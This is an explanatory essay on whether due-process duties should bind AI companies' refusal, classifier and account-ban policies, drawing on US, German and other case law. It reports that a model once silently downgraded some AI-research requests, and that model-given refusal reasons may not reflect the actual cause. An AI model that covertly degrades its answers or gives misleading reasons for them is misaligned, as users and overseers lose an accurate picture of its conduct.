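# Should public-law duties such as due process bind AI companies' model behavior policies?

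## AI companies' behavior rules and what due process would ask of them

Public-law duties are the duties that constitutional and administrative law place on the state when it exercises power over people. Due process, one of the oldest, requires fair procedure before, or soon after, someone loses something that matters, such as a welfare payment or a license to practice a trade. AI companies make decisions that are similar in form. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, decide what their models will and will not do, and for whom, and they enforce those decisions by declining requests and closing accounts. A company's model behavior policy consists of its rules on these matters and the way it enforces them.

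Lawyers disagree about whether AI companies should owe their users the due process that governments owe the people they govern. In US law, most constitutional rights restrain only the government, so a banned user ordinarily has no constitutional claim against the company. German courts let constitutional rights influence relations between private parties, and the European Union's Digital Services Act imposes duties of notice and appeal on online platforms. Opponents of such duties for AI companies argue that safety rules must change quickly and that explaining them helps people evade them.

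The dispute concerns what AI companies do to their users. It does not concern a government agency that uses an AI model to decide who gets benefits or whom to investigate, because the agency already owes due process whatever tools it uses. It also does not concern what governments do to AI companies. On June 12, 2026, for example, the Trump administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign nationals, so it shut the models off for everyone. Masnick (2026), on the technology-policy site Techdirt, complained that this happened "with zero due process". Because the government had made the decision, any claim to a hearing was against the government.

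### The layers behind a refusal or a ban

When users do not get what they ask for, they see a single outcome that up to five layers of the company's system may have produced.

The outermost is the usage policy, a published text addressed to users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people who reach it through another company's product, and prohibits uses ranging from weapons design and malware to erotic chat. Anthropic revises the text every year. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), posted on October 8, most of the latest changes clarify existing rules. The new version gathers scattered rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section, adds controls for uses in which Claude takes physical actions autonomously, and forbids sustained, needless cruelty toward the models. Anthropic will apply the cruelty rule only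 in "extreme cases", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). The update also loosened some rules. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalized vote targeting. Anthropic offers to email people when the policy changes, and this time it gave five weeks' notice before the new text took effect on November 12.

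The same policy lets Anthropic act against a user "if we suspect that you may have violated" the rules, so it need not establish a violation first. It may warn the user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. According to a machine-generated comparison by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the policy's previous version mentioned neither warnings nor limits.

A model specification describes how the model should behave. Unlike a usage policy, it is written mainly for the people who train the model and, increasingly, for the model itself. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) summarizes the company's Model Spec as principles for maximizing helpfulness and user freedom while minimizing harm through sensible defaults. Anthropic calls its counterpart a constitution. A specification can tell the model to decline a request that the usage policy permits,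 so the model may refuse a user who has broken no rule.

Developers train a model to follow the specification by rewarding answers that fit it and penalizing answers that do not, over a great many examples, until the model tends to respond as intended. When the model later declines a request, the refusal need not involve looking up any clause. Any reason it gives is generated text like the rest of the answer and may not match the actual cause. This complicates proposals to require reasons from AI companies, because for many refusals nobody made a decision in the ordinary sense or recorded the grounds for one.

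Safety classifiers are separate models that score requests or answers for danger and can block, cut off or reroute them. Anthropic runs them on every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. They check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a user can set one off with text that somebody else wrote. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the company is also adding "a range of account trust signals" to its safeguards, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. That seems to mean the same words could pass or fail depending on which account sent them.

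The last layer is account enforcement, which involves human reviewers. It consists of warnings, restrictions, suspensions and bans that apply to a user rather than to a single request. OpenAI's post on community safety describes how this works for suspected violence. Automated tools flag an account or a conversation. Trained reviewers then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's pattern of behavior over time, and they dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. If they find a bannable offense, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, and it may ban the person's other accounts too. OpenAI says it uses people at this stage because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

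The companies' help pages explain what a user can do next. The main ones are *OpenAI account warnings, safety suspensions, and closures*, which OpenAI was updating in mid-November 2026, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* covers content that its automated tools catch in ordinary chats.

### From a partial answer to a report to the police

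The table runs from the mildest action to the gravest.

| Action | What the user learns | Review on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | Only what the model writes | Feedback button |
| Refusal by the model | The model's own message, with or without a reason | Feedback button |
| Block before or during an answer | At Anthropic, a stopped conversation or, for developers, a stop reason; OpenAI may warn or simply block | Edit and retry; feedback |
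| Switch to a weaker model | Anthropic shows a notice and labels the answer with the model's name | Edit and retry; feedback |
| Identity, age or credential check | OpenAI shows instructions and any deadline in ChatGPT | Help from customer support |
| Warning | OpenAI sends a notice with a reason | Appeal link at OpenAI; an email address at Anthropic |
| Temporary suspension | OpenAI sends an email with instructions | Appeal link in that email |
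| Ban | OpenAI sends a notice with a reason; Anthropic shows a restricted-account screen at login | Appeal link or form at OpenAI; form behind the login at Anthropic |
| Report to police | OpenAI promises no notice | OpenAI mentions none |

Users may not notice when a model leaves something out of its answer. OpenAI, for example, trains ChatGPT to discuss violence for historical or educational purposes while omitting detailed operational instructions. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look for help elsewhere, but it need not say why, which in legal terms is notice without reasons.

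When OpenAI's automated tools find a problem in an ordinary chat, the company typically warns the user or blocks the answer, and it may stop the user from sharing the chat. It bans people on this basis only in "a very limited set of circumstances". If OpenAI stops the distribution of a GPT, its name for a custom version of ChatGPT, the person who built it can appeal inside the product. OpenAI describes no such appeal for a user whose single prompt it blocked.

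Anthropic's switch to a weaker model, which it calls a fallback, sits between a refusal and an answer. Four kinds of request to Fable 5 and 5.1 can trigger it:

- offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits;
- much of biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and drug design;
- attempts at distillation, that is, extracting a model's outputs or reasoning in order to copy its abilities;
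- a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models.

Claude then reruns the request on an Opus model, and the conversation stays there until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Opus 5 and 5.5 block distillation attempts with no fallback.

Anthropic describes the Fable safeguards as "intentionally broad". It tells users to expect frequent fallbacks even in routine security work, and it does not recommend the models for professional biology research. Users still pay for a request that a biology, distillation or frontier-development classifier blocks before any output appears. Anthropic says this disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and it applies the charge in the categories where its rate of mistaken blocks is lowest. If a classifier cuts off a response midway, the user pays for the input and any output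 that had already appeared.

The visible notice resulted from a dispute. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its system card, a long document of safety disclosures, revealed that the model would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development, as Fortune (2026) reported. Researchers protested, and by June 11 Anthropic had promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, collected the company's statements. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, and the company could ship it quickly with very few mistaken blocks. Anthropic now called the choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. As Willison quotes it, the company accepted that users should be able to see what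 safeguards exist and why. Within days, then, Anthropic had agreed to give notice even though, by its own account, this meant delay and wider blocking.

Users may still not be notified when they use a model through another company's product. Many programmers use Claude through the code editor Cursor, and one asked on Cursor's forum, in *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, how to tell when the switch had happened. The reply was that Anthropic makes the decision and Cursor shows no separate indicator.

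Identity and credential checks reverse the usual order by requiring users to prove something before they get access. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for legitimate security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for research organizations, and it adjusts safeguards for those it accepts. OpenAI may disable a user's account if they do not complete a required identity or age check. On an earlier help page, from June 2026, OpenAI gave customers in Italy 60 days to complete the age check before it disabled their accounts.

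For suspensions and bans, the quality of the notice matters most, because a user can hardly answer an accusation without knowing what it is. OpenAI says that its notice gives the reason and the available next steps. But in December 2025, a user who posted *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* quoted the whole email, which said that OpenAI had "identified activity in your OpenAI account that is not permitted under our policies" and was ending access immediately. It didn't specify the rule or the activity. This is only one email, and it predates the current help page, so OpenAI's notices may be fuller now. At login, the user sees a message that the account "has been deleted or deactivated". People who deleted their own accounts see the same message, according to OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account*.

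Anthropic still lets banned users log in to export their data or delete their account, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic pauses an organization for unusual activity, a member can request a review with one click. In November 2026, the appeals page carried a warning that replies were taking longer than normal.

Reporting a user to the police differs from a company's other actions because the police can arrest the user. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", after a deeper investigation using structured criteria. It keeps those criteria flexible because a user may plan violence without stating the target, the means and the time. Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities, and also cases where a child may be at imminent risk of abuse.

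### Three episodes from 2026

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a time-stamped copy of the company's status updates, puts the first report at 13:26 UTC, when OpenAI was investigating what looked like a login problem. At 15:19 the company acknowledged the error. It wrote on its status page, "An issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended." The company restored access and worked through the effects on subscriptions and credits. A second copy, Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), lists the incident's duration as 2 hours and 42 minutes and adds that the affected users received an email. OpenAI did not give the cause or the number of accounts in its updates.

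All of that comes from OpenAI's own admission, but what happened to particular users is less certain. In the thread *Account Deactivated* on the company's developer forum, one user wrote that a ban email had arrived on June 5 and that an automated rejection had followed the appeal. OpenAI's support staff suggested a second appeal but could give no timeline. It is unclear whether that account was among those banned by mistake. In a post under the same title, a user said OpenAI had conceded the error in reply to an appeal but never restored the account. If these reports are accurate, the company fixed the error for most people at once, as it would fix an outage, while its appeal procedure failed some individuals.

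The October episode involves Anthropic, and the account of it is third-hand. *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) cites the Russian site Kod.ru for a report that Anthropic banned users from Russia and Hong Kong who had reached Claude through a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location. Anthropic reportedly called its decisions on their appeals "final". It publishes the rule involved, listing account creation from an unsupported location among its grounds for a ban. If the report is accurate, Anthropic had the facts right, and the users' objection was to the rule or to the lack of any further appeal.

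The same article, from a site that covers and promotes VPNs, is the fullest account of the complaints that began on November 7. ChatGPT users, some of them paying $200 a month, said OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. One reported belonging to OpenAI's access program for cybersecurity specialists and protecting the login with a physical security key. Another said OpenAI had linked the account to a previously banned one that the user knew nothing about, and had rejected the appeal in about an hour. A third, a customer for about four years, said the first rejection came within minutes and the second, of a detailed appeal, came in about one minute, which the user called "too fast for anyone to have read it."

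Very little of this is established. OpenAI's support account replied on the forum but declined to discuss appeals, pointed to the official form and gave no reason for the ban. By November 8 the company had not explained the closures or said how many there were. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the bans were mistaken or whether they were part of a single wave. A rejection within a minute suggests that the decision was automated. OpenAI's published commitment would not rule that out, since the company promises to "review those appeals to confirm the outcome" without saying that a person will do it.

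### The parts of due process

In US law, due process comes from the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which forbid government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without it. Courts have interpreted this to require that the person receive notice of the decision, a statement of reasons, a real chance to answer, and an impartial decision-maker. The statement of reasons must explain what the authority decided, under which rule and on what facts. Timing also matters because a hearing held before the loss protects a person better than one held a year afterward.

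The companies' procedures meet some items on this list better than others. A banned user generally gets notice and a chance to respond, but only after losing access. As for impartiality, Anthropic's Safeguards Team both enforces the usage policy and investigates appeals, and the company does not say whether a different team member reviews the case on appeal. A user who encounters a Fable fallback gets notice and can consult a list of the likely categories, but can respond only by sending feedback, which Anthropic uses to improve the classifier and not to reopen the decision.

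How much procedure the Constitution requires depends on what is at stake, and two US Supreme Court decisions show how much it can vary. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City welfare recipients sued because officials had stopped their payments, or were about to, without a hearing. After they sued, the city adopted a new procedure. It would send recipients a letter with reasons at least seven days before stopping payments, and they could reply in writing to a more senior official. They could have an oral hearing only after the payments had ended.

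The Court held, by five votes to three, that this was not enough. Welfare was a statutory entitlement, and cutting off an eligible person by mistake could take away "the very means by which to live while he waits", so the hearing had to come before benefits stopped. Recipients had to be allowed to appear in person, present evidence, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they had one. The official had to decide on the evidence given at the hearing and state the reasons, and could not have taken part in the original decision. The Court thought writing was a poor substitute for two reasons that also apply to an online appeal form: many recipients could not write well enough to make their case, and a written reply cannot adjust to what the decision maker seems to find important.

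Six years later *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) went the other way. George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, concluded that his disability had ended, and wrote to him with its reasons. He disputed them by letter and lost the benefits. He could still have had a full hearing afterward, with back pay if he won, but he argued that *Goldberg* entitled him to one first. The Court disagreed, and to explain why it set out three factors that American courts have used ever since:

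1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The private interest was smaller than in welfare cases because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so a worker who lost them was less likely to be destitute than a welfare recipient, although the Court admitted that a final decision could take more than a year. The risk of error was lower because the question was mostly medical, and doctors' written reports settle such questions more reliably than they settle disputes over a witness's honesty. The parties disagreed about how often the agency erred. The reversal rate was 58.6 percent for reconsidered decisions that people appealed, but 3.3 percent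 for all decisions. For the government, hearings before every termination would cost money that might come out of the benefits.

Rough arithmetic can express the second and third factors. Let *L* be the loss from a mistaken decision, *p* the probability of a mistake under the present procedure, *q* the probability with an added safeguard, and *C* the burden the safeguard adds per case. The safeguard is justified when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. The Court did not state its test as a formula, and some of what it weighs, such as the dignity of being heard, has no obvious number. But the arithmetic shows why a high error rate alone does not justify a safeguard. If an appeal would repeat the same mistakes, *p* and *q* are equal and the appeal prevents no losses. For an AI company, *L* could be one lost answer or years of stored work, and *C* would have to include any help that an explanation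 gives to people trying to get around the company's rules.

All of these duties are procedural, meaning that they govern how a decision maker applies a rule to a person but don't limit the rule's content. For example, Anthropic forbids erotic chat. If it bans a user for this, the user could demand, under a procedural duty, to know the charge and to show that the conversation was about something else. Forcing Anthropic to allow erotic chat would require a substantive limit on its rules, such as a right of free expression that binds the company. People can favor procedural duties for AI companies without favoring substantive ones.

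US law makes a related distinction between decisions about individuals and rules for everyone. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver without hearing each owner, because hearing everyone is impractical when a measure affects so many people. By that reasoning, banning a user calls for individual procedure, but a new usage policy or a newly trained model does not.

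Safety classifiers don't fit neatly on either side of the line between individual decisions and general rules. Each block affects one person's request but results from a threshold the company set for everyone. Anthropic states in its policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and its Fable safeguards are deliberately broad. If a classifier blocks a toxicologist's lawful question that the company's own rules allow, that is a false refusal, even though the classifier worked as designed. A hearing could establish that the toxicologist is honest and the request permitted, but it would not change the threshold, so the toxicologist's next question might be blocked too.

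## The view that constitutional rights should bind powerful companies

Constitutions restrain governments because governments can take things from people who have little chance to resist or leave, and because officials make mistakes and sometimes abuse their position. Some legal scholars argue that a few technology companies now hold the same kind of power over their users. If these scholars are right, the reasons for making a government explain itself and listen to people also apply to those companies. This scholarship is usually called digital constitutionalism, and most of it concerns social media and predates ChatGPT.

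### The argument from private power

Celeste (2019) treats digital constitutionalism as an ideology, one that seeks to carry today's constitutional values over into digital life. In Celeste's account, constitutional law protects fundamental rights and balances powers against each other. It developed when the state was the dominant power, so it binds the state directly and relies on the state to ensure that private parties respect people's rights. Celeste argues that technology companies upset this arrangement because they control the tools through which people exercise many of their rights, and calls them "a new dominant actor beside nation-states". Private violations of rights are not new, Celeste acknowledges, but these companies control a large part of everyday life for an unprecedented number of people. This argument from scale leaves open how large or indispensable a company must be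 before constitutional duties bind it.

De Gregorio (2022), in *The Law of the Platforms*, looks at the kind of power platforms hold rather than the amount. A platform writes its terms of service, which De Gregorio likens to legislating. It removes posts and closes accounts, which is the work of an executive branch. When someone complains about a post, it weighs the speaker's rights against the complainant's, as a court would. One organization does all three, with no separation of powers. Ordinary businesses also impose standard contracts on their customers, but they depend on public authorities to enforce them. A landlord, for example, generally needs a court order to evict a tenant. A platform can enforce its terms itself, immediately, by changing what its software lets the user do.

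AI companies fit most of this description. Anthropic writes its usage policy, trains the model, runs the classifiers, closes accounts and decides the appeals. The judicial part fits less well, because De Gregorio has in mind a platform that must choose between two parties, for example a speaker and someone the speaker has defamed. When Claude declines a request, there is often no identifiable person on the other side, only a worry about what somebody might do with the answer.

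Companies can reply that users agreed to the terms. Suzor (2016), in *Digital constitutionalism*, tested that reply by comparing the terms of service of the 15 largest English-language social media platforms with the values of the rule of law. Most platforms reserved the right to close an account at any time, and most of those said they could do so for any reason or none. Facebook's terms, the most generous to users, allowed it to act against people who violated the "letter or spirit" of the terms or created legal risk for the company, but Suzor thought even this left Facebook almost complete control. Only about half the platforms promised to tell users when the terms changed.

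Suzor argues that agreeing to such terms is hardly consent, because people rarely read them, cannot bargain over them and find it hard to leave an established network. Suzor also rejects the idea that the relationship is purely private, since the state creates the property rights that platforms rely on and enforces their contracts. By Suzor's standards, Anthropic's usage policy is better than most of the 2016 terms, because it ties bans to suspected violations and offers notice of changes. But Anthropic still has a great deal of discretion, because it may act on suspicion alone.

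Suzor describes the framework as "not prescriptive" and accepts that there can be legitimate reasons for decisions that are neither accountable nor predictable. The framework is meant to show people which protections they are giving up, so that they can ask whether they really agreed to it. Suzor concentrates on procedure, arguing that people around the world agree far more about fair procedure than about which speech to allow. At a minimum, a platform that shuts someone out should follow its own rules in doing so. Someone could accept all of this and still think that courts should not apply the constitution to a company.

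*Online Rulers as Hybrid Bodies* (Fischman-Afori, 2020) proposes treating the major online platforms as hybrids, partly private and partly public. Some European legal systems already treat certain private organizations this way and impose some public-law standards on them directly. Courts could then gradually require transparency, equal treatment and reasons from the platforms. One advantage is that a court would not have to choose between treating a company as a government and treating it as a private individual.

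A later article by Fischman-Afori, *Content Moderation by AI Systems*, considers platforms that use AI to decide which posts to remove. It draws three duties from administrative law: to give reasons that people can understand, to have a human with real discretion review the decision, and to let the affected person be heard. The duty to give reasons is hard to meet because an AI system reaches its output through statistical patterns that may mean nothing to the person affected. Fischman-Afori therefore puts most weight on the human reviewer, who can consider the case afresh and explain the new decision, whereas another AI system may repeat the original mistake. Fischman-Afori thinks human review is appropriate at least where a removal affects something important, such as political speech. The ChatGPT users who reported losing their appeals within minutes in November 2026 were in effect complaining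 that they never got human review.

These writers show that companies resemble governments, but the differences may matter too. A government can imprison and tax people, and they cannot opt out of it as they can cancel a subscription. A company also has rights of its own, so a court that makes it hold a hearing has to consider its freedom to run its affairs as it likes, a concern that does not arise with a welfare office. The German courts have spent decades working out how much of a constitutional right remains once judges take the other side's rights into account.

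### Lüth and indirect horizontal effect

In the early 1950s Erich Lüth, a press official in Hamburg, called on film distributors and the public to boycott *Unsterbliche Geliebte* (*Immortal Beloved*), which Barnert and Doll's *Conference Impressions* calls a tearjerker. Its director, Veit Harlan, had made the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß* under the Nazis. The companies behind the new film sued, and a civil court ordered Lüth to stop, as JTA's *German court bans boycott propaganda against immortal beloved* reported at the time. The court relied on a provision of the Civil Code that makes people liable for intentionally harming others in a way that offends good morals.

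Lüth complained to the Federal Constitutional Court and won. The judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfGE 7, 198* (1958), is the source of what German lawyers call indirect horizontal effect, the influence of constitutional rights on private disputes through the interpretation of private law. It works in four steps:

1. Basic rights exist primarily to protect citizens against the state, but they also express "an objective scale of values" that applies throughout the legal system.
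2. Private law contains deliberately open phrases, such as "good morals" and "good faith". Judges have to give these phrases a meaning, and they must do so in light of those values.
3. A judge exercises state power. A judge who ignores the effect of basic rights on private law therefore infringes the rights of the party who loses as a result.
4. That party can take the judgment to the Constitutional Court.

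Under indirect horizontal effect, a private party owes a duty under private law rather than the constitution itself, but the constitution helps determine what that duty is. A banned user sues the company under contract or property law and argues that the judge must read that law with the constitution in mind. Under direct horizontal effect, the user could sue the company for breaching the constitutional right itself.

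Lüth needed the constitution to protect him from a court order that private companies had obtained to stop him from speaking. Requiring a private organization to hear someone before excluding them goes further, and the leading example came from football sixty years later.

### The football fan

In 2006 a sixteen-year-old supporter of Bayern Munich went to an away match at MSV Duisburg. Afterward he was in a group of Bayern fans that clashed with Duisburg fans. There were injuries and damage, and the police held about 50 people to establish their identities. Prosecutors investigated the boy on suspicion of rioting. At the suggestion of the local police chief, the Duisburg club then banned him from every stadium in Germany until June 2008. It could do this because the professional clubs had authorized one another to issue bans on behalf of all. The prosecutors later dropped the case as minor,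 but Duisburg kept the ban without hearing him. Bayern expelled him and canceled his annual pass.

He lost in three civil courts and complained to the Federal Constitutional Court about their judgments. Although the stadium ban had expired by then, the judges considered his complaint in the *Order of the First Senate of 11 April 2018* (2018), partly because the affair could still damage his reputation. They added that a case typically takes longer to go through three levels of civil courts than a stadium ban lasts, so rejecting complaints about expired bans would usually prevent a constitutional ruling.

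The Court began by explaining that the constitution's protection of a general freedom to act as one likes is mainly a defense against the state. Citizens are free in principle, and the state must justify interfering with that freedom. A fan therefore could not override a club's property rights merely because he wanted to watch football. The constitution's guarantee of equal treatment also did not generally require private parties to treat each other equally. People may normally choose whom they contract with, when and on what terms.

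The Court then identified circumstances in which equal treatment matters between private parties. The club had excluded one person unilaterally, under an owner's right to set house rules. It had chosen to open its matches to a large audience without distinguishing between individuals. The exclusion considerably affected the person's ability to take part in social life. An organizer in that position takes on a special responsibility and may not exclude particular people without a factual reason. The Court did not require a monopoly, but it said that monopoly or "structural advantage" could also be a source of this kind of power where a company does not rely on house rules.

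The Court derived the procedural duties from the requirement that a ban have a factual reason. A club must make reasonable efforts to investigate, which in principle includes hearing the person before imposing a ban. It must also give its reasons if the person asks, because nobody can properly challenge a ban in court without knowing the grounds. In justified cases, the club may impose the ban first and hear the person later. The Court linked these duties to the punitive effect of a stadium ban. It left the details to the civil courts, which were to consider the size of the crowds and the danger from violent groups.

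The standard of proof is low. A club needs specific, proven facts weighty enough to support a concern about future trouble, but it need not show that someone broke any law. While an investigation is pending, it may rely on the judgment of the police or prosecutors if it checks that the allegations are plausible.

The Court ruled against the fan. It accepted the civil judges' finding that he had knowingly moved in groups prone to violence, which justified the ban even after prosecutors dropped their case. It also rejected his complaint that the club had never heard him, noting that he had been able to answer the club's reasons in the civil courts and that the football association's updated guidelines now provided for a hearing, normally before the ban. The order came almost ten years after the ban had ended. A banned user could cite the principle it set out, although that principle did not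 help the fan himself.

### Facebook in the German courts

The following year the Constitutional Court had an early opportunity to extend these ideas to a social network, but it left the main question open. Facebook had blocked the page of Der III. Weg (The Third Way), a small far-right party, over a post that the company classed as hate speech. On May 22, 2019, days before the European Parliament election, the Court issued an interim order requiring Facebook to restore the page until the election was over. It weighed the harm that a mistaken decision would do to each side. The party could not rerun the campaign if it wrongly lost its page, whereas Facebook would have to tolerate the page for only a few days. The judges said that the law had not yet settled what a social network owes its users, and that the answer might depend on factors such as the network's market dominance and how much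 people depended on it.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, gave a fuller answer on July 29, 2021. In August 2018 Facebook had deleted two users' hostile posts about migrants and temporarily stopped them from posting, commenting or sending messages. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's summary of the court's press release, *Germany’s federal court declares Facebook’s hate speech curbs to be in breach* (2021), the judges accepted that the users had agreed to Facebook's terms by clicking a button in a pop-up window. But German law invalidates standard terms that unreasonably disadvantage the other party, contrary to good faith. Judges must interpret open-ended words such as "unreasonably" in light of basic rights, which here meant weighing the users' freedom of expression against Facebook's freedom to pursue its business.

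The judges decided that Facebook could set rules stricter than the criminal law, delete posts that broke them and block the people responsible. To keep those powers, however, it had to commit itself in its terms to a procedure:

- tell users about the removal of a post, at least afterward;
- tell them in advance about an intended block of their account;
- give the reason in both cases;
- let them respond, and then make a new decision.

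Facebook's terms did not contain these commitments, so the clauses on removals and blocks were void. The court ordered the company to restore the posts.

The Facebook users thus won without having to show that the company had misjudged their posts. The football fan lost, even though nobody at the club had heard him, because the judges examined only his ban and found facts to support it. In the Facebook cases, the judges examined the standard terms behind every ban and found them invalid, so the company had no power under them to act against these users. Reviewing the terms gives a company a much stronger incentive to write a fair procedure. This approach also has an uncomfortable result, because Facebook had to restore posts that it might have been entitled to delete under better terms.

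Germany's Federal Supreme Court based its 2021 Facebook rulings on ordinary civil law. Etteldorf (2021), in *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective*, points out that the court did not assume that a private company has constitutional obligations. A German statute already required social networks to take certain precautions when they removed some kinds of illegal content. The rulings extended similar protection to posts that were lawful but broke Facebook's own rules, and the EU's Digital Services Act later imposed comparable duties.

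Facebook welcomed the finding that it could enforce its own standards. But its lawyer had called prior hearings "completely impractical", because there were hundreds of cases a day and each new insult encouraged like-minded people. The court's distinction between posts and accounts partly addresses the concern about delay, since Facebook can take down an insult immediately and explain itself afterward. It has to wait only before it blocks the account. Every removal still entitles the user to a reason, a reply and a second look, however, and the volume of these reviews could be the greater problem for a service that makes far more decisions than Facebook's lawyer had in mind.

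### Brazil, South Africa and India

Stein observes in *Lüth and Elfes* that courts elsewhere have used *Lüth* to develop their own approaches. Some countries have moved closer to direct effect.

The closest case to an account ban is *RE 201.819*, which Brazil's Supreme Federal Court decided in 2005. A composers' association had expelled a member without giving him a full opportunity to defend himself. A majority held that the constitutional rights to due process and a defense applied directly to the expulsion, even though the association was private. The association was part of the system through which Brazilian composers collect royalties, so losing membership affected the man's ability to earn money from his work. The majority relied on that quasi-public role, so its reasoning would not apply in the same way to a chess club that expelled a member.

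South Africa's constitution provides that the Bill of Rights can bind private persons, depending on the nature of the right and of the duty it would impose. In *AB v. Pridwin Preparatory School* (2020), a private school had ended two brothers' enrollment because of their father's behavior, using a clause that let either side cancel with a term's notice. Although the parents had signed the contract and the school had followed it, the Constitutional Court held that the school could not end the enrollment without giving the family a fair opportunity to be heard about the children's best interests. The judges relied on the right to basic education and the special protection that the constitution gives children. Adults who lose a chatbot subscription could not invoke either right so easily.

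The Indian Supreme Court made the broadest statement. In *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023), four of five judges held that people can enforce the constitutional rights in Articles 19 and 21, which include free speech and personal liberty, against private parties as well as the state. The case arose from a politician's public remarks about a rape investigation and did not involve a company excluding anyone. Banned users in India could try to rely on the ruling, but the judges did not work out what notice or hearing a private business would owe them.

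The Brazilian and South African decisions are more useful guides because each court, on the particular facts, required a private body to give someone a hearing. In both cases the person faced a loss that most people would consider serious, a source of income in the Brazilian case and a school place in the South African one. Neither court suggested that private bodies must follow a procedure every time they refuse someone.

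### Banning a chatbot user

Suppose OpenAI bans a German user from ChatGPT, and the user asks a court to apply the reasoning of the stadium order. The user could easily show that OpenAI offers the service to a large audience without distinguishing between individuals. Almost anyone who meets the age and location requirements can sign up, much as almost anyone can buy a football ticket. An applicant whom Anthropic rejected from its verification programs for security and life-science work would have a weaker claim, because those programs exist to select among applicants. So would a large business that had negotiated its own contract. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Decision in “Stadium Ban” proceedings clarifies the indirect horizontal effects* (2018), a summary the Court published with the order, there is no basis for such procedural guarantees where the parties freely settle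 their mutual obligations.

The ban is also unilateral. A club relies on its ownership of the ground, while OpenAI would rely on its terms and its control of the service. That difference probably matters little, because the Court was willing to find the same kind of power in a monopoly or a structural advantage. Whether OpenAI has such an advantage depends partly on whether the user can switch to another service.

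The impact on social life is much harder to establish. A football match is a gathering, and the fan could not attend one in any stadium covered by the ban for about two years, whereas most people use a chatbot alone. The football clubs issued bans on each other's behalf, but OpenAI does not do this for its competitors, so a ban from ChatGPT does not in itself keep anyone out of Claude. However, some users would lose years of stored work or a tool they need for their job, which is arguably worse than missing football. The Court listed a service's importance in society among the factors judges may consider. A judge could use that to count work and learning as part of social life, but this would extend the order. It would also be easier to justify for a programmer who depended on the account than for someone who used it to plan holidays.

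If the court accepted the analogy, a company that answered a request for reasons with nothing more specific than OpenAI's ban email of December 2025 would fall short of the German standard. A ban based on an automated flag that nobody had checked might also fall short, for lack of reasonable investigation. The clubs could rely on prosecutors, who may open an investigation only when facts give rise to suspicion. An AI company usually has only its own classifiers and reviewers, so it would have more checking to do.

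The companies' practice of hearing users only after a ban would also be an issue, because under the stadium order the hearing comes first unless there is a good reason to delay it. A company could easily justify a delay when it suspects a user of planning violence. It would be harder to justify one when the alleged offense is having an account in the wrong country, since waiting a few days before banning the user would rarely hurt anyone.

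In other respects, the order would suit the companies fairly well. Anthropic could still act on suspicion, provided the suspicion rested on specific facts. Bans for association with others could also be upheld. The fan lost because of the people he was with, and a ChatGPT user whose account OpenAI links to a previously banned one is in a similar position. But the judges stressed that the fan had acted knowingly. Under the German approach, a user who did not know about the other account, as one user claimed in November 2026, should at least have a chance to say so to someone willing to consider it.

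The Facebook rulings may offer a banned user a better route, because they concern online accounts and do not depend on participation in social life. But they do depend on freedom of expression, which fits chatbot use less well, because Facebook had silenced people who were addressing the public, while ChatGPT users mostly write to a machine and read what it produces. The German constitution also protects the freedom to inform oneself from generally accessible sources, and a court might decide that a chatbot is such a source. It could then review AI companies' terms as the Federal Court of Justice reviewed Facebook's, and void any power to ban users without notice, reasons and a second decision.

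### Refusing one request

The stadium analogy mostly does not fit when the model declines a single request. Unlike a banned spectator, the user still has access and can ask for something else. Losing one answer seldom has a considerable effect on anyone's social life. A refusal is also not usually a punishment, since it need not imply that the user did anything wrong. A hearing beforehand would make no sense for a decision that takes a second or two and that the user can often contest by rephrasing the question.

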